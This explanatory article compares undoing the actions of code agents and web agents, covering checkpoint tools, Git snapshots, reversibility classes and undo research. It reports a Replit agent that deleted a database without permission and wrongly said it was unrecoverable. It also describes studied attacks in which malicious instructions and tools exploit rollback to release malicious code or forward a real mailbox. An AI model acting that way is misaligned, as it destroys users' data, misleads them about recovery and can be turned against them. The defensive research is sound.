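# Undoing the actions of AI agents: web purchases compared with file changes

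## What has to be restored when an agent's action is undone

In an AI agent, a language model picks an action, other software carries it out, and the model uses the result to pick the next action. A code agent reads and edits the files of a software project and runs commands in it. A web agent clicks, types and moves between pages in a browser to do things like book a room or buy a spare part. Both kinds of agent make mistakes, and undoing an action means removing or offsetting its result by any method.

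Suppose a user asks a code agent to change a setting in a test configuration, and the agent changes the production configuration instead. If the editor kept a copy of the file from before the edit, the user can restore it exactly. Suppose instead that a web agent is asked to buy two office chairs and orders twelve. The browser's back button returns to the basket page, and the software that runs the agent can even delete its record of pressing the order button, but the shop still has an order for twelve chairs. Its payment provider has reserved money on a card, and someone in a warehouse may have started packing.

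Undoing a purchase differs from undoing a file change because of where the changed state is stored and who can write to it. The difference does not depend on how serious the mistake is, since a wrong production setting in a file can do far more damage than an order for ten extra chairs.

### Three kinds of state

The first thing to restore is the agent's own memory of the task: the conversation, the plan, the results so far, and the notes on which steps are complete. Because this is all data, the software that runs the agent can cut it back to any earlier point. In *Revisable by Design*, a theory of agents whose users change their minds midway, Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) call this memory epistemic state and treat it as always recoverable.

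The workspace, meaning everything the agent works on that its operator controls, also has to be restored. For a code agent, this is the project's files and often the programs running alongside them. For a web agent, it is the browser, including its tabs, cookies and half-filled forms.

Everything else is the outside world, including the shop's order book, the bank's ledger, a colleague's inbox, and what people have read and now know. According to *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run over long periods, payments and sent messages often have no literal undo because the agent does not own the records. Of the 435 works the survey coded, only 27 exposed any rollback mechanism.

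Zhai and colleagues distinguish two kinds of state and put both files and orders under "world state", which they describe as partly recoverable. The finer split is more useful for comparing code agents with web agents because it separates files from orders. A file's category can change, however, since a file in a shared folder belongs to the workspace only until a colleague opens it and acts on its contents.

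Existing products save different parts of what an undo has to restore. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a security study, examined twelve agent systems that can make a checkpoint, a saved record of chosen parts of the state. LangGraph, a framework for building agent workflows, saves the agent's memory and its progress through the task. Cline, a coding agent, saves the project's files in a shadow Git repository, a version history separate from the project's own, and lets the user restore the files, the task history or both. E2B, which rents out isolated cloud machines for agents, saves a whole machine, including its files and running processes. According to Google's documentation, the rewind feature in its Agent Development Kit (ADK) restores the state of the current session but not state that belongs to the user or the application as a whole, and the developer is responsible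 for restoring external systems.

### What a rollback leaves in place

Rollback is undo by restoring a checkpoint. Wu and colleagues model it by treating the agent system as a set of components, each with a state of its own: the main agent, a helper agent, the conversation record, the file system. A checkpoint covers some of these components, and the set it covers, written $K$, is its recovery boundary. When a rollback happens at time $t$, each component inside $K$ returns to its saved value. A component of the agent system that lies outside $K$ may keep its present state, restart from an older one, or come back rebuilt from some other source. The outside world stays as it is at $t$. In a shortened form of the formula that Wu and colleagues give, the situation from which the agent resumes is

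$$
X = \big( S_K^{c},\; U,\; W^{t} \big)
$$

where $S_K^{c}$ stands for the components inside $K$ as they were at the time $c$ of the checkpoint, $U$ for the uncovered components in whatever state they happen to come back, and $W^{t}$ for the outside world at the moment of the rollback.

In the chair example, suppose the system makes a checkpoint at 10:00, the agent places the order at 10:01, and the user rolls back at 10:05. The agent's memory returns to its 10:00 state, with a full basket and nothing bought, but the order for twelve chairs still exists. This combination is new, because until the rollback the agent had a record of the order. Wu and colleagues describe two possible problems. The agent may have lost the order number it would need to cancel (an orphaned effect), or it may conclude that the task is unfinished and order again (effect replay). In the example of the wrong configuration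 file, no such mismatch arises, provided that the file lies inside $K$ and nothing outside $K$ has used it yet.

A larger checkpoint shrinks $U$ but does not affect $W^{t}$. Wu and colleagues tested five systems on 347 benchmark tasks each, restored a randomly chosen checkpoint from every run, and looked for mismatches that could affect the outcome of the task. In 67.2% of the 1,735 executions, some internal state that the checkpoint had missed was different after the restore from what it had been at the time of the checkpoint. E2B, which snapshots the whole machine, had no such mismatches. But in 55 of its 241 executions of command-line tasks, the restored state still relied on some external fact that had changed since the checkpoint. These results support the general form of the formula, but they don't show how often a web purchase goes wrong, because the benchmarks consist mostly of terminal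 commands, databases and a simulated household.

### Rollback, inverse and compensation

Restoring a checkpoint is one way to undo an action, and its advantage is that it requires no knowledge of the action. The editor can put the old configuration file back without any record of which lines the agent changed.

An exact inverse is a second action that cancels the first, so it needs no saved copy. *Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026), which describes an interface for supervising agents that operate ordinary applications, gives the example of a checkbox on an unsubmitted form. The agent ticks the box, then unticks it, and no trace remains.

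A compensating action offsets an earlier action without erasing it. For example, a shop charges a buyer for twelve chairs and then refunds ten. The final balance is correct, but the bank statement shows both the charge and the refund, and the buyer was without the refunded money for some days.

Database researchers distinguished actions that can be undone from those that cannot long before there were AI agents. Jim Gray (1981) sorted the actions within a transaction into three kinds. The system may ignore unprotected actions, such as work on a temporary file, if the transaction fails. It must be able to undo or redo protected actions. Of the third kind, real actions, he wrote, "once done, the action cannot be undone." In a later interview with the programmers' magazine Dr. Dobb's, he pointed to the undo command of a word processor, which works because the program keeps a journal of old values.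 His examples of real actions were drilling a hole in a piece of metal and firing a missile, for which he said one can only compensate.

*Cordon* (2026), a design that brings transactions to language-model agents, uses much the same division. It rolls back local changes, while external effects need to be delayed, audited or compensated for. Delay is included because a rollback cannot recall output that has left the system, which the distributed systems literature calls the output commit problem. In database terminology, a long task is a saga if each step has an offsetting step planned from the start to compensate for it.

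An inverse and a compensating action can look identical on a screen. "Remove from basket" and "cancel order" each take one click, but cancelling an order leaves behind an order number, a confirmation email and perhaps a fee. Even a deletion can be a compensating action. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) created a table in a small SQLite database and then dropped it. This normally returned the database to its former logical state, but when the table numbered its rows automatically, dropping it left an empty internal table behind.

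Waghmare and Sufi set three requirements for exact restoration. A full record of the earlier state must exist. The party undoing the action must be able to write that state back without another person's help. No outside party can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. A perfect log of the agent's actions would satisfy at most the first requirement. The configuration file meets all three, as long as no server has loaded it. The order fails the second because the agent has no write access to the shop's database, and it fails the third as soon as the warehouse acts on it.

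### The reversibility classes

Zhai and colleagues sort every action by its effect on the world, then ask what happens if the user later wants something incompatible with it.

| Class | Condition | Examples | Cost of a change of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idempotent (I) | The action leaves the world unchanged | Reading a file, fetching a web page | None |
| Reversible (R) | An exact inverse exists | Creating a file, then deleting it | Running the inverse, usually cheap |
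| Compensable (K) | No exact inverse, but a further action leads to an acceptable state | Booking a ticket, then cancelling for a fee | Always above zero |
| Irreversible (X) | No compensation exists, or its cost is prohibitive | A settled payment, deleting the only copy of some data | The agent cannot fully meet the new wish |

The definition of a reversible action is that some action $a^{-1}$ exists for which

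$$
\mathrm{exec}(a^{-1}) \circ \mathrm{exec}(a) \equiv \mathrm{id}.
$$

Read from right to left, the formula means that carrying out $a$ and then its inverse leaves the world as if nothing had happened. The name of the first class, "idempotent", is confusing because elsewhere in computing it describes an action that has the same effect whether it happens once or several times. Such an action can change the world, as setting a switch to "on" does. Zhai and colleagues give this usual condition as their formula, but their description in words is stricter and requires that the world stay unchanged, so they mean "read-only".

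For a whole task $T$ with a set of available tools $\mathcal{A}_T$, they define the reversibility ratio

$$
\rho(T) = \frac{|\{a \in \mathcal{A}_T : \mathrm{class}(a) \in \{I, R\}\}|}{|\mathcal{A}_T|}.
$$

A shopping agent might have eight tools: search, open a page, read reviews, check stock, add to basket, remove from basket, place an order, and write to the seller. The first six are read-only or reversible, so the ratio $\rho$ is 6/8, or 0.75. The ratio ignores how often the agent uses each tool, so an agent that searches forty times and orders once gets the same score as one that does the reverse. Zhai and colleagues derive that a run of $n$ actions will contain on average at least $(1-\rho)n$ irreversible actions. This holds only if the agent uses its tools about equally often, and a shopping agent does not. For forty actions, the formula gives an average of at least ten irreversible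 ones, but an ordinary purchase has one. The ratio also gives a five-euro order and a five-thousand-euro order the same weight.

The experiment by Zhai and colleagues supports the general idea better than it supports the ratio. Agents running on the model DeepSeek-V3 worked through simulated event planning, travel booking and publishing tasks, and the user's wishes changed partway through. A separate instance of the same model graded the results from 1 to 5. The experiment compared an agent that rolled back and compensated with an idealised one that was given the final wishes at the start. When every tool was read-only or reversible, the first agent scored 0.19 points lower. At ratios of 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, it scored 0.77, 0.68 and 0.44 points lower. The gap was therefore wider when some tools had no exact inverse, but it did not grow steadily as the ratio fell. Because the tools were simulated,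 undoing an action never required a real seller's agreement.

### One action, several classes

An action's class in the table can change with the circumstances, as sending an email shows. Zhai and colleagues list it as compensable, since the sender can follow up with a correction. Waghmare and Sufi, who use five classes, put any intended disclosure to outsiders in their most severe one, because a later message does not make the recipient forget the first. Both classifications are reasonable, but they rest on different ideas of an acceptable end state. A correction is enough for a wrong meeting time but not for a leaked salary list. The class also depends on the mail program, because if it holds outgoing messages for ten seconds, sending has an exact inverse during that time.

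Whether a hotel booking can be undone may depend on when it is cancelled. If the hotel allows free cancellation until Friday evening and charges the full price afterwards, cancelling on Thursday costs nothing, but cancelling on Saturday recovers nothing. *POLAR* (2026), a system that screens an agent's actions before they run, has a separate category for such reversals, which count in full while a stated bound holds and as zero afterwards. A high fee can have the same effect as a missed deadline. A 400-euro flight is still compensable if the cancellation fee is 20 euros, but hardly so if it is 390. The definition of the irreversible class allows for this by including prohibitive cost, though what is prohibitive depends on who is paying.

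Whether unsaved text can be recovered after a browser tab is closed depends on the page and the browser set-up. Waghmare and Sufi typed text into test forms, closed the tab and reopened it. Text in a plain text box came back in their Chromium and Firefox set-ups but not in their Safari set-up. Text in a rich editor, which has formatting buttons, was lost in all three, while a page that saved each keystroke locally restored everything in all three. They ran the browsers in different ways, so the difference in the plain text box results may not be due to the browsers alone.

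Even a file edit, the standard example of an action that is easy to undo, becomes harder to undo once someone else changes the file. In all four of Waghmare and Sufi's test files, restoring the whole saved copy worked when nobody had touched the file since the agent's edit. When someone else had changed another paragraph in the meantime, the same restoration erased that person's work in all four.

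Labels based on a tool's name are, unsurprisingly, unstable. Waghmare and Sufi's project had drafted a class for each of 536 agent tools. When Sufi reviewed a sample with AI assistance, 75 of his 148 ratings matched the draft and 67 were more severe. This is decent evidence that a tool's name and description aren't enough to settle its class, but weak evidence about which labels are right, because one co-author was approving ratings mostly proposed by a machine.

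*Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming* (2021), a paper on automated planning, defines reversibility relative to a set of starting states. It calls an action uniformly reversible if the same sequence of steps undoes it from every state in the set. Adding a chair to a shopping basket may not be uniformly reversible. "Remove item" restores a basket that was empty, but if the basket already held one such chair and "remove item" deletes the whole line, both chairs are removed.

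*Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (2026) distinguishes two strengths of reversal for actions with uncertain results. A plan weakly reverts an action if, whatever the action's outcome, the original state is among the states in which the plan can end. It strongly reverts the action if the original state is the only state in which it can end and remains reachable at every step. If a shop may either accept a cancellation request or refuse it permanently, then asking to cancel reverts the order only weakly, even ignoring emails and fees, because the plan can end with no order or with an order that the agent can no longer cancel. The reversal is strong if the shop is certain to accept, or if the agent can keep asking until the shop accepts and acceptance always remains possible. A web agent that sees a cancel button can therefore infer at most that weak reversal is available.

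## How code agents revert file changes, and where that stops

A code agent doesn't need a seller's consent to restore a file. The software that runs the agent can copy the project before a change and restore the copy afterwards. Many coding tools do this with Git, the version-control program that most software projects already use to track their history.

### How Git stores a snapshot

Git keeps a database of objects and names each one by its hash, a fingerprint calculated from the object's content. A blob holds the content of one file. A tree lists the name and hash of every file and subdirectory in one directory. A commit records a whole snapshot by storing the hash of the top directory's tree. It also records the previous commit, the author, the date and a message. A ref is a name, such as a branch name, that points to one commit.

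Because the hash depends only on content, Git stores identical content once. If an agent changes one line of `config/production.yaml` in a project with 1,000 files, the next snapshot needs four new objects: a blob for the changed file, a tree for the `config` directory, a tree for the top directory, and a commit. For the other 999 files, the trees point to blobs that already exist. Each commit therefore describes the complete project but takes up little more space than the changed file. Changing even one byte of a large file can use a lot of space, because Git stores the full content in a new blob and compresses it against the old version only later, if at all.

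### A second repository beside the project's own

Many tools record agent edits in a separate shadow repository, because committing every edit to the project's own repository would fill the team's history with half-finished states. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes one in detail. Its recovery system keeps a Git repository outside the project and points it at the live project directory. The repository has its own index, the list from which Git builds the next commit. The system uses only Git's low-level commands, which write objects and commits without touching the project's files.

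With the wrong configuration file from the previous section, saving and restoring go like this:

1. The agent is about to edit `config/production.yaml`. The system hashes the project's files, stores any content that is new, builds the trees and writes commit A to the shadow repository.
2. The edit runs. When the agent's next step begins, the system saves the project again as commit B.
3. Someone notices the mistake and chooses commit A.
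4. The system compares the present files with the tree of commit A. It deletes files that A does not contain and writes back those that differ or are missing.

Products differ in when they save. Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the terminal, saves when the user approves a file edit but before the edit runs. According to Google's *Checkpointing*, the program stores the project files, the conversation and the pending edit together. After a restore, it proposes the same edit again, which the user can change or ignore. Cline's *Checkpoints* describes a commit after every edit or command, so three edits in a row leave three points to return to.

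Hermes, a general-purpose agent, saves a checkpoint before it edits files and before it runs shell commands that it recognises as destructive, such as `rm` (delete) or `sed -i` (edit a file in place). According to Nous Research's documentation for Hermes, *Checkpoints and /rollback*, it saves at most one checkpoint per directory in each turn of the conversation. If the agent makes six edits to a directory in one turn, the user can return to the state before the first edit but not to the state between the third and the fourth. Hermes also saves the current state before restoring an earlier one, so the user can undo the rollback.

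Hermes also tries to avoid the loss that Waghmare and Sufi saw in their tests, where restoring a whole file erased another person's later work. It keeps a ledger with the hash of every file its editing tools have written. If a file's content no longer matches its hash, someone has probably edited it since, so a normal rollback skips the file and lists it for the user. This preserves the user's edits but also leaves any agent mistakes in that file. A normal rollback should also skip files that the agent changed with `sed -i`, because the ledger covers only the editing tools. A full restore reverts these files, but it also overwrites the user's edits.

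### What the checkpoints cover

Wu and colleagues sort checkpoint systems by whether they mainly restore the agent framework's state, the workspace's files, or a whole machine. The table adds details from the makers' current documentation, including LangChain's for LangGraph, Anthropic's for its coding agent Claude Code, and E2B's for its cloud machines, which it calls sandboxes.

| System | What it saves | When it saves | Limits |
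|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Messages, intermediate results and pending steps | At each step of the workflow | No project files or running programs |
| Gemini CLI | Project files, conversation and pending edit | Before an approved file edit | Off by default |
| Cline | Project files, linked to a point in the task history | After each edit or command | Can be slow and take much storage in very large projects |
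| Hermes | Project files | Before an edit or a recognised destructive command | Off by default; 20 checkpoints per project, 500 MB in total, no file over 10 MB |
| Claude Code | Files changed by its editing tools, and the conversation | At each user prompt | File copies for the latest 100 checkpoints, for about 30 days |
| E2B | Files, memory and running processes | When the developer's program asks | Open connections drop; going back means starting a new sandbox |

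Restoring a LangGraph checkpoint alone would not fix the wrong configuration file. The agent's memory would return to the moment before the edit, but the file would keep the new setting. Steps after the checkpoint also run again, which can repeat an effect outside the workflow. LangChain warns in its guide to going back to old checkpoints that "LLM calls, API requests, and interrupts fire again".

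Claude Code can undo a narrower range of file changes than the tools with a shadow repository. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's software development kit backs up a file before one of the agent's editing tools changes it. If the agent deletes or moves a file with a shell command, there may be no backup. Anthropic warns in the Claude Code documentation that such changes "cannot be undone through rewind". A rewind also leaves in place most edits by subagents (helper agents that the main agent starts) and skips files that are links to other files. Anthropic recommends Git for permanent history and describes its own checkpoints as "not a replacement for version control".

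Most of the limits in Hermes keep checkpoints from using too much time and storage. It skips directories with more than 50,000 files and folders such as `node_modules`, which holds downloaded program libraries. It takes no checkpoints when the agent's terminal runs in a container, a closed-off environment with its own file paths. If the project contains another Git repository, the checkpoint may hold only a reference to that repository's latest commit, without any uncommitted work. Hermes then blocks a full rollback, which is safer than reporting success when files are missing. A failed snapshot does not stop the agent's tools, which is less safe because the agent can then delete files that have no checkpoint. Users who depend on the feature should look at the list of checkpoints before starting risky work.

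An E2B snapshot can restore a test database that the agent started inside the sandbox, still running and with its data in memory, but it involves a short pause that breaks open connections. E2B's *Filesystem-only snapshots* describes a lighter option that keeps the disk but not the memory, so the machine has to reboot when it resumes.

Wu and colleagues found mismatches in uncovered state in 67.2% of their test runs, but the rate varied across the five systems. Mismatches appeared in 95% of runs for CrewAI (another workflow framework), 86% for LangGraph, 82% for Cline, 73% for Hermes and none for E2B. Saving the project files therefore closed only a small part of the gap, because terminal tasks also depend on running programs and other state outside the project folder.

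Saving files also created a problem that the two workflow frameworks did not have. In 72% of Cline's runs and 69% of Hermes's, the restored parts were inconsistent with each other, typically because the files and the conversation came from different moments. Cline lets the user restore one without the other. Hermes removes only the latest turn of the conversation, however old the restored files are. Wu and colleagues do not use these percentages to rank the products, because the systems save at different moments.

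One of their attacks on Hermes shows how such a contradiction can do damage. The user asked the agent to remove malicious code from a project, check the result and prepare a release. Hermes made a checkpoint, the agent removed the code, and the project passed a security scan. Malicious instructions that the agent had loaded then caused an error, and the user rolled back to the checkpoint. The rollback restored the malicious code but left the agent's record of the passed scan in place, so the agent released the project without scanning it again. Nobody had forged the scan or tampered with the checkpoint.

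### Keeping a lesson from the failed attempt

Restoring the conversation together with the files removes that contradiction, but it also removes the agent's knowledge of what went wrong, and the agent may then make the same mistake again. Two research systems from 2026 deal with this by exempting a written note from the rollback. One is AgentRewind. The other is Rollback-Induced Reflection (RIR), which Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, describe with the rule

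$$
(s_t,\; h_t,\; M) \;\longrightarrow\; (s_r,\; h_r,\; M^{+}).
$$

Here $s$ is the state of the environment, such as the files, and $h$ is the agent's history on its current path. Both go back from the present step $t$ to an earlier step $r$. The notes $M$ carry over as $M^{+}$, which adds what the agent learned between $r$ and $t$.

In AgentRewind, the agent itself decides when to go back. One tool shows it up to 80 earlier points, with a summary of what happened after each. A second tool returns it to the chosen point and requires a note to the restored agent, for example about which assumption turned out to be false. The system then restarts the agent and reads the earlier model responses and command results from a log instead of running the commands again, so their side effects do not happen twice.

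Zhuang and colleagues tested this on MettleBench, a set of 82 software engineering tasks that they built from five existing benchmarks. Each task has 5 to 12 requirements in a fixed order, which the agent cannot see. When the agent submits its work, it learns only the first requirement it has failed to meet. A run succeeds if the agent meets every requirement, and fails if the same requirement is the first unmet one for five submissions in a row. The table gives success rates averaged over three runs.

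| Strategy after a rejected submission | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Continue from the present state | 62.2% | 33.7% |
| Continue, with a second model checking every action for safety | 34.1% | 36.2% |
| Start again from scratch, with notes on earlier failures | 78.0% | 43.1% |
| AgentRewind | 87.8% | 51.2% |

One task shows why it helps to go back only part of the way. The agent had to repair a library for astronomical image files, then build a catalogue of test images without changing six deliberately broken ones. Because of a wrong setting, the catalogue program overwrote the broken files. An agent that continued from there recreated files with the same faults but not the same contents, and failed. Starting from scratch restored the six files but discarded the repairs to the library, and 26 restarts never produced a complete solution. AgentRewind went back to just before the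 catalogue step, which restored the six files and kept the repairs, and then finished the task.

Zhuang and colleagues also tested the system with GPT-5.4, removing one part at a time. The success rate fell from 87.8% to 51.2% without the notes, and to 65.9% when the conversation was not rolled back. It was lowest, at 43.9%, when the conversation was rolled back but the files were not. Agents that never rewound succeeded 62.2% of the time, so rewinding only the agent's memory can be worse than not rewinding at all. A web agent is in much the same position if its memory is rolled back to a full basket after it has placed the order.

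The size of the gain probably depends partly on the benchmark. Its tasks include many ordinary operations that the tools themselves cannot reverse, such as deleting a column from a database table, and rewinding helps most with these. On all 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, which other researchers designed, AgentRewind succeeded in 83.1% and the agent that simply continued in 78.7%, a difference of four tasks. On MettleBench, the smaller model's success rate was not statistically significantly higher with AgentRewind than when starting from scratch. In every case, an outside checker notified the agent that its work had failed. Code agents in daily use often have no such checker, and they can rewind only after someone or something notices the mistake.

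RIR depends less on the agent noticing that it is stuck. The same language model, called separately as a reviewer, checks the run at varying intervals and whenever the agent asks to go back. If the reviewer decides on a rollback, the system looks for the latest checkpoint without the obstacle, to discard as little good work as possible. The notes kept after a rollback may say how the environment behaves and why the last attempt failed, but they leave out the agent's current situation. For example, after a rollback in a simulated house, a note that the key was in the drawer may still be useful, but a note that the agent has the key would now be false.

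Yu and colleagues tested RIR on household tasks, simulated science experiments and general research questions, but not on coding benchmarks. With the model DeepSeek-V3, RIR's average success rate was 69.4%, against 62.9% for an agent with no recovery method. The science experiments show the separate effects of RIR's notes and rollback most clearly. The agent with no recovery method solved 67.9% of them. Notes alone raised that to 70.5%, rollback alone to 69.4%, and the two together to 76.8%. The combined gain of about nine percentage points was more than twice the sum of the separate gains. With the newer model Qwen3.8-27B, however, an approach that used written reflection but no rollback did slightly better than RIR on the research questions.

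### Changes that a file restore does not reach

Exact restoration requires a full record, the ability to write it back, and nobody else acting on the change. These methods also require copying that uses few enough resources to be repeated every few seconds or minutes. A test workspace with one agent meets all four conditions, which partly explains the good results. In ordinary software work, any of these conditions can fail.

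The copy is often incomplete even inside the project folder. AgentRewind, for example, does not save `.env` files, which commonly hold passwords and settings. Leaving secrets out of the shadow repository is sensible, but it means a rewind would not fix a wrong production setting in such a file. AgentRewind also doesn't save empty directories or most file permissions.

The tools also don't undo changes to a project's Git history, even though they are built on Git. A shadow repository records the project's files but not the project's own commits. When the project folder is itself a repository, AgentRewind restores the files but leaves in place any commits the agent made and any history it rewrote. The user can usually repair this with Git, because old commits remain in the database for some time after the last branch pointing to them is gone. But Git eventually removes objects that no ref leads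 to, and a command can make it do so immediately. One MettleBench task built around this danger requires the agent to remove leaked passwords from a repository's entire history and also rescue colleagues' commits that are no longer on any branch. If the agent purges the passwords first, it permanently destroys the colleagues' work.

Once the agent has pushed a commit to a shared server, restoring the local files doesn't change the server's copy. The agent may have permission to remove the commit from the server, but colleagues who have already downloaded it will still have it. The usual fix for a faulty line of code is a new commit that reverses the change, a compensating action that leaves both commits in the history. If the commit leaked a password, the owner has to replace the password even if every copy of the commit is deleted, because someone may already have read it.

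Restoring a file also does not undo a deployment, which puts a new version of the software on the servers that customers use. If a deployment included the wrong configuration file, restoring the file on the developer's computer leaves the servers running with the wrong setting. A second deployment can correct the servers, but it cannot take back the emails the service sent or the prices customers saw in the meantime.

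Whether an agent's changes to a database can be undone depends largely on where the database runs. A small database stored as a file in the project may be part of every checkpoint. A database inside an E2B sandbox is restored along with the sandbox. A company's production database usually runs on a separate service, which the coding tool's checkpoint doesn't include. Even when a backup exists, restoring it can erase valid changes, which rarely happens with a source file. If the backup is from 10:00 and customers placed orders until 10:05, a plain restore removes those five minutes of orders along with the agent's mistake.

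In the best-known incident of this sort, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, which runs a community for entrepreneurs, reported in July 2025 that a coding agent from the software platform Replit had deleted a database without permission and told him that the data could not be restored. IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* quotes a Replit spokesperson who said that the agent had "hallucinated" this answer and that the platform's checkpoints had reversed the deletion. Replit then changed the agent so that it would search the company's documentation before answering such questions.

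The account of the recovery comes from Replit, which had an interest in reporting a success. If it is accurate, more could be recovered in this case than the agent said. An agent could as easily make the opposite error and promise to restore something for which no copy exists. Whether a change can be undone depends on the platform's backups and permissions, so users should check those rather than rely on the agent's answer.

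Some companies are trying to make more agent actions reversible. Rubrik, a data security company, released a rewind function in August 2025 that takes snapshots of files, databases, configurations and code repositories. Its general manager for AI, Devvret Rishi, told IT Brew that one-way transactions such as bank transfers remain harder to undo, as do actions "outside of your four walls of control". In the same article, Avinash Rajeev of the consultancy PwC suggested a more modest measure, which is to have the agent call a fixed script for critical jobs such as updating a database, because the script can first write an "undo file" with the original state or the exact inverse operation.

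A restore can also cause new harm if something outside the boundary has changed since the checkpoint. Wu and colleagues demonstrated this with Cline and a test email service that applied each command to whichever mailbox was selected. The agent was working with a disposable mailbox and a real one. Cline made a checkpoint just before the agent set up mail forwarding on the disposable mailbox. The agent then selected the real mailbox to inspect it, a malicious tool caused an error, and the user restored the earlier task history. The agent saw the forwarding step as unfinished and repeated it, but the real mailbox was still selected, so the service began forwarding that mailbox's messages.

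Cline's documentation says that with checkpoints, "the cost of a mistake drops to nearly zero". It suggests letting the agent run edits and commands without asking for approval, then rolling back if the result is wrong. This is reasonable for edits to project files but much riskier for commands. A single command can push a commit, start a deployment or delete a remote database, and the approval prompt may be the only chance to stop it.

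## Why a submitted web order cannot be restored the same way

A code agent's files and their saved copies usually sit on machines that its operator controls, but an online order spreads within minutes to several companies' machines. Tracing one small mistake in a file and one in an order from start to finish shows where restoring stops working.

### Three files and two kettles

A user asks a code agent to put the day first in the dates on a company's invoices. By mistake, the agent changes the date format in three files that produce tax reports. The agent software writes the model's new content for each file to the disk, then runs the project's tests, which read the files and print a result. The mistake affects only the user's computer, which holds the conversation, the files and the test results, so the software can undo it by copying the three old files back from a checkpoint.

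Another user asks a web agent to buy one kettle for $38. The agent presses "Add to basket", the page is slow to react, and the agent presses again. It then overlooks the total of $76 and presses "Place order". In a typical shop, roughly the following happens:

1. The browser sends the order to the shop's server.
2. The server writes an order record and lowers the number of kettles in stock from 40 to 38.
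3. The shop's payment provider asks the buyer's bank to approve $76, and the bank sets the money aside.
4. The shop sends a confirmation page to the browser and an email to the user.
5. The warehouse software puts two kettles on a worker's list, and the worker packs them.
6. A courier collects the parcel and scans it into the courier company's own system.

| What changed | Who holds it | What the agent's operator can do alone |
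|---|---|---|
| Three project files | The user's computer | Restore them exactly |
| The web agent's memory and browser | The operator's computer | Restore them from a checkpoint |
| Order record and stock count | The shop | Ask the shop to change them |
| The $76 set aside | The buyer's bank | Wait for the shop or the bank to release it |
| Confirmation email | The user's mail provider | Delete it, which does not cancel the order |
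| Packing list and parcel | The warehouse | Nothing |
| Delivery record | The courier | Nothing |

Existing rollback tools for web agents cover little of this table. Zhuang and colleagues describe one of them, WebRollback, as specialised in browser navigation.

### What the agent cannot write, see or reverse

The code agent's software could restore the files because it could write to the disk. The shop's server accepts only the requests its programmers have programmed it to handle, and none of these returns the order database to its state at 10:00.

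Even the shop can't undo the purchase by writing old values back, because, as with restoring a database backup, this can erase other customers' valid changes. Suppose the agent buys two kettles, reducing the stock count from 40 to 38, and another customer then buys three, reducing it to 35. If the shop restores the count to 40, it will include three kettles that have already been sold. Gray (1981), in *The Transaction Concept*, described a solution for records that change only by addition and subtraction. The system logs the size of each change instead of the values before and after it. Adding two kettles back gives the correct count of 37, regardless of the order in which the changes happened. Gray wrote that nobody knew how far this method would generalise. It works for stock counts but not for a confirmation email, which has no number to adjust.

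The web agent also can't see most of what it would need to restore. Dihan, Hashem and colleagues (2025), in *WebOperator*, a system that lets web agents explore several paths, separate the full state $s$ of a web environment from the observation $O(s)$ that the agent receives. The observation contains the page and its address but not the hidden data on the server. Two different states can therefore look identical to the agent:

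$$
O(s_1) = O(s_2) \quad \text{although} \quad s_1 \neq s_2 .
$$

The order page for a kettle may show "Processing" both before anyone in the warehouse has looked at the order and while a worker is taping the box shut. A web agent sees only the page, so it can neither save a full copy of the shop's state nor check whether an undo has restored it. A code agent, by contrast, can compare the hash of every file before and after a restore.

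The web also has no general undo request. HTTP, the protocol that browsers use to communicate with servers, leaves each site to decide which changes a user can reverse, so an agent has to learn each shop's rules. One shop might let buyers change the quantity for a few minutes after ordering. Another might cancel only whole orders, so a user who ordered two kettles but wants one has to cancel the order and buy one again, perhaps at a higher price.

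Gray described the same difficulty, giving the example of a human travel agent who books flights, cars and hotel rooms from separate companies. When the customer cancels the trip, the travel agent "cannot unilaterally abort" a completed booking and has to arrange a cancellation with each company. Gray proposed that every booking return the name and details of the transaction that would reverse it, so that the travel agent's system could log them. If no automatic reversal existed, the logged step could be a message asking a person for help. A shop could similarly send cancellation instructions in a fixed format with each confirmation. Without these, the web agent has to search the shop's pages for a cancel button.

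### Other people start to act

An order is meant to make other people do something. A changed file in a private project folder has no such effect until someone publishes it or a running program loads it.

Database designers have long known that undoing a change becomes harder once others have used it. Gray described a transaction that reads another's unfinished changes and then becomes final. If the transaction that made those changes fails, undoing it properly would mean also undoing the one that read them, which is already final. Databases prevent this by hiding a transaction's changes from others until it is final. A code agent's project folder is similarly private as long as nobody else is working in it. A shop, however, passes an order on as quickly as it can because customers want fast delivery.

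Each handover makes the order harder to undo. In the first few minutes, the shop may only have to change its own records and tell the bank to release the money. Once the worker has packed the kettles, someone has to unpack them and put them back on the shelf. Once the courier has the parcel, the buyer may have to wait for it and send one kettle back. The agent often can't tell from the page which stage the order has reached. If it spends twenty minutes comparing ways to cancel, the easiest one may no longer be available.

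### When no answer arrives

Sometimes the agent doesn't know whether there is anything to undo. Suppose it presses "Place order" and the browser times out after thirty seconds. The request may never have reached the shop, the shop may have created the order but its reply was lost, or the server may still be waiting for the bank. The agent sees the same error in each case, but it should order again only in the first. If it orders again in the second, the user will get a duplicate order. If it wrongly concludes that the order failed, it has no reason to cancel it.

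Over an unreliable connection, the sender cannot tell whether a message was lost because the receiver crashed or lost on the way. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, 2002) describes how a system can avoid this uncertainty when it controls both ends of the connection. If the receiving program crashes, the system hides the timeout from the sender, keeps the message and delivers it after the receiver recovers. This requires both programs to take part in the same recovery procedure, which an agent and an unrelated shop do not share.

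A code agent can usually settle a similar doubt by opening the file. A web agent can check the list of past orders, but an order the server is still processing may not appear there yet. Shops can remove much of the doubt by accepting a reference number with each request and recognising repeats, but the agent can't add this feature itself.

### Real actions and the moment of commitment

Gray's 1981 examples of real actions, which nothing can undo, included moving an aeroplane's wings and dispensing cash. He illustrated the limits of a log with the Greek myth of Theseus, who unwound string on his way into the Labyrinth. Theseus could follow the string back out, but doing so did not revive the Minotaur he had killed inside.

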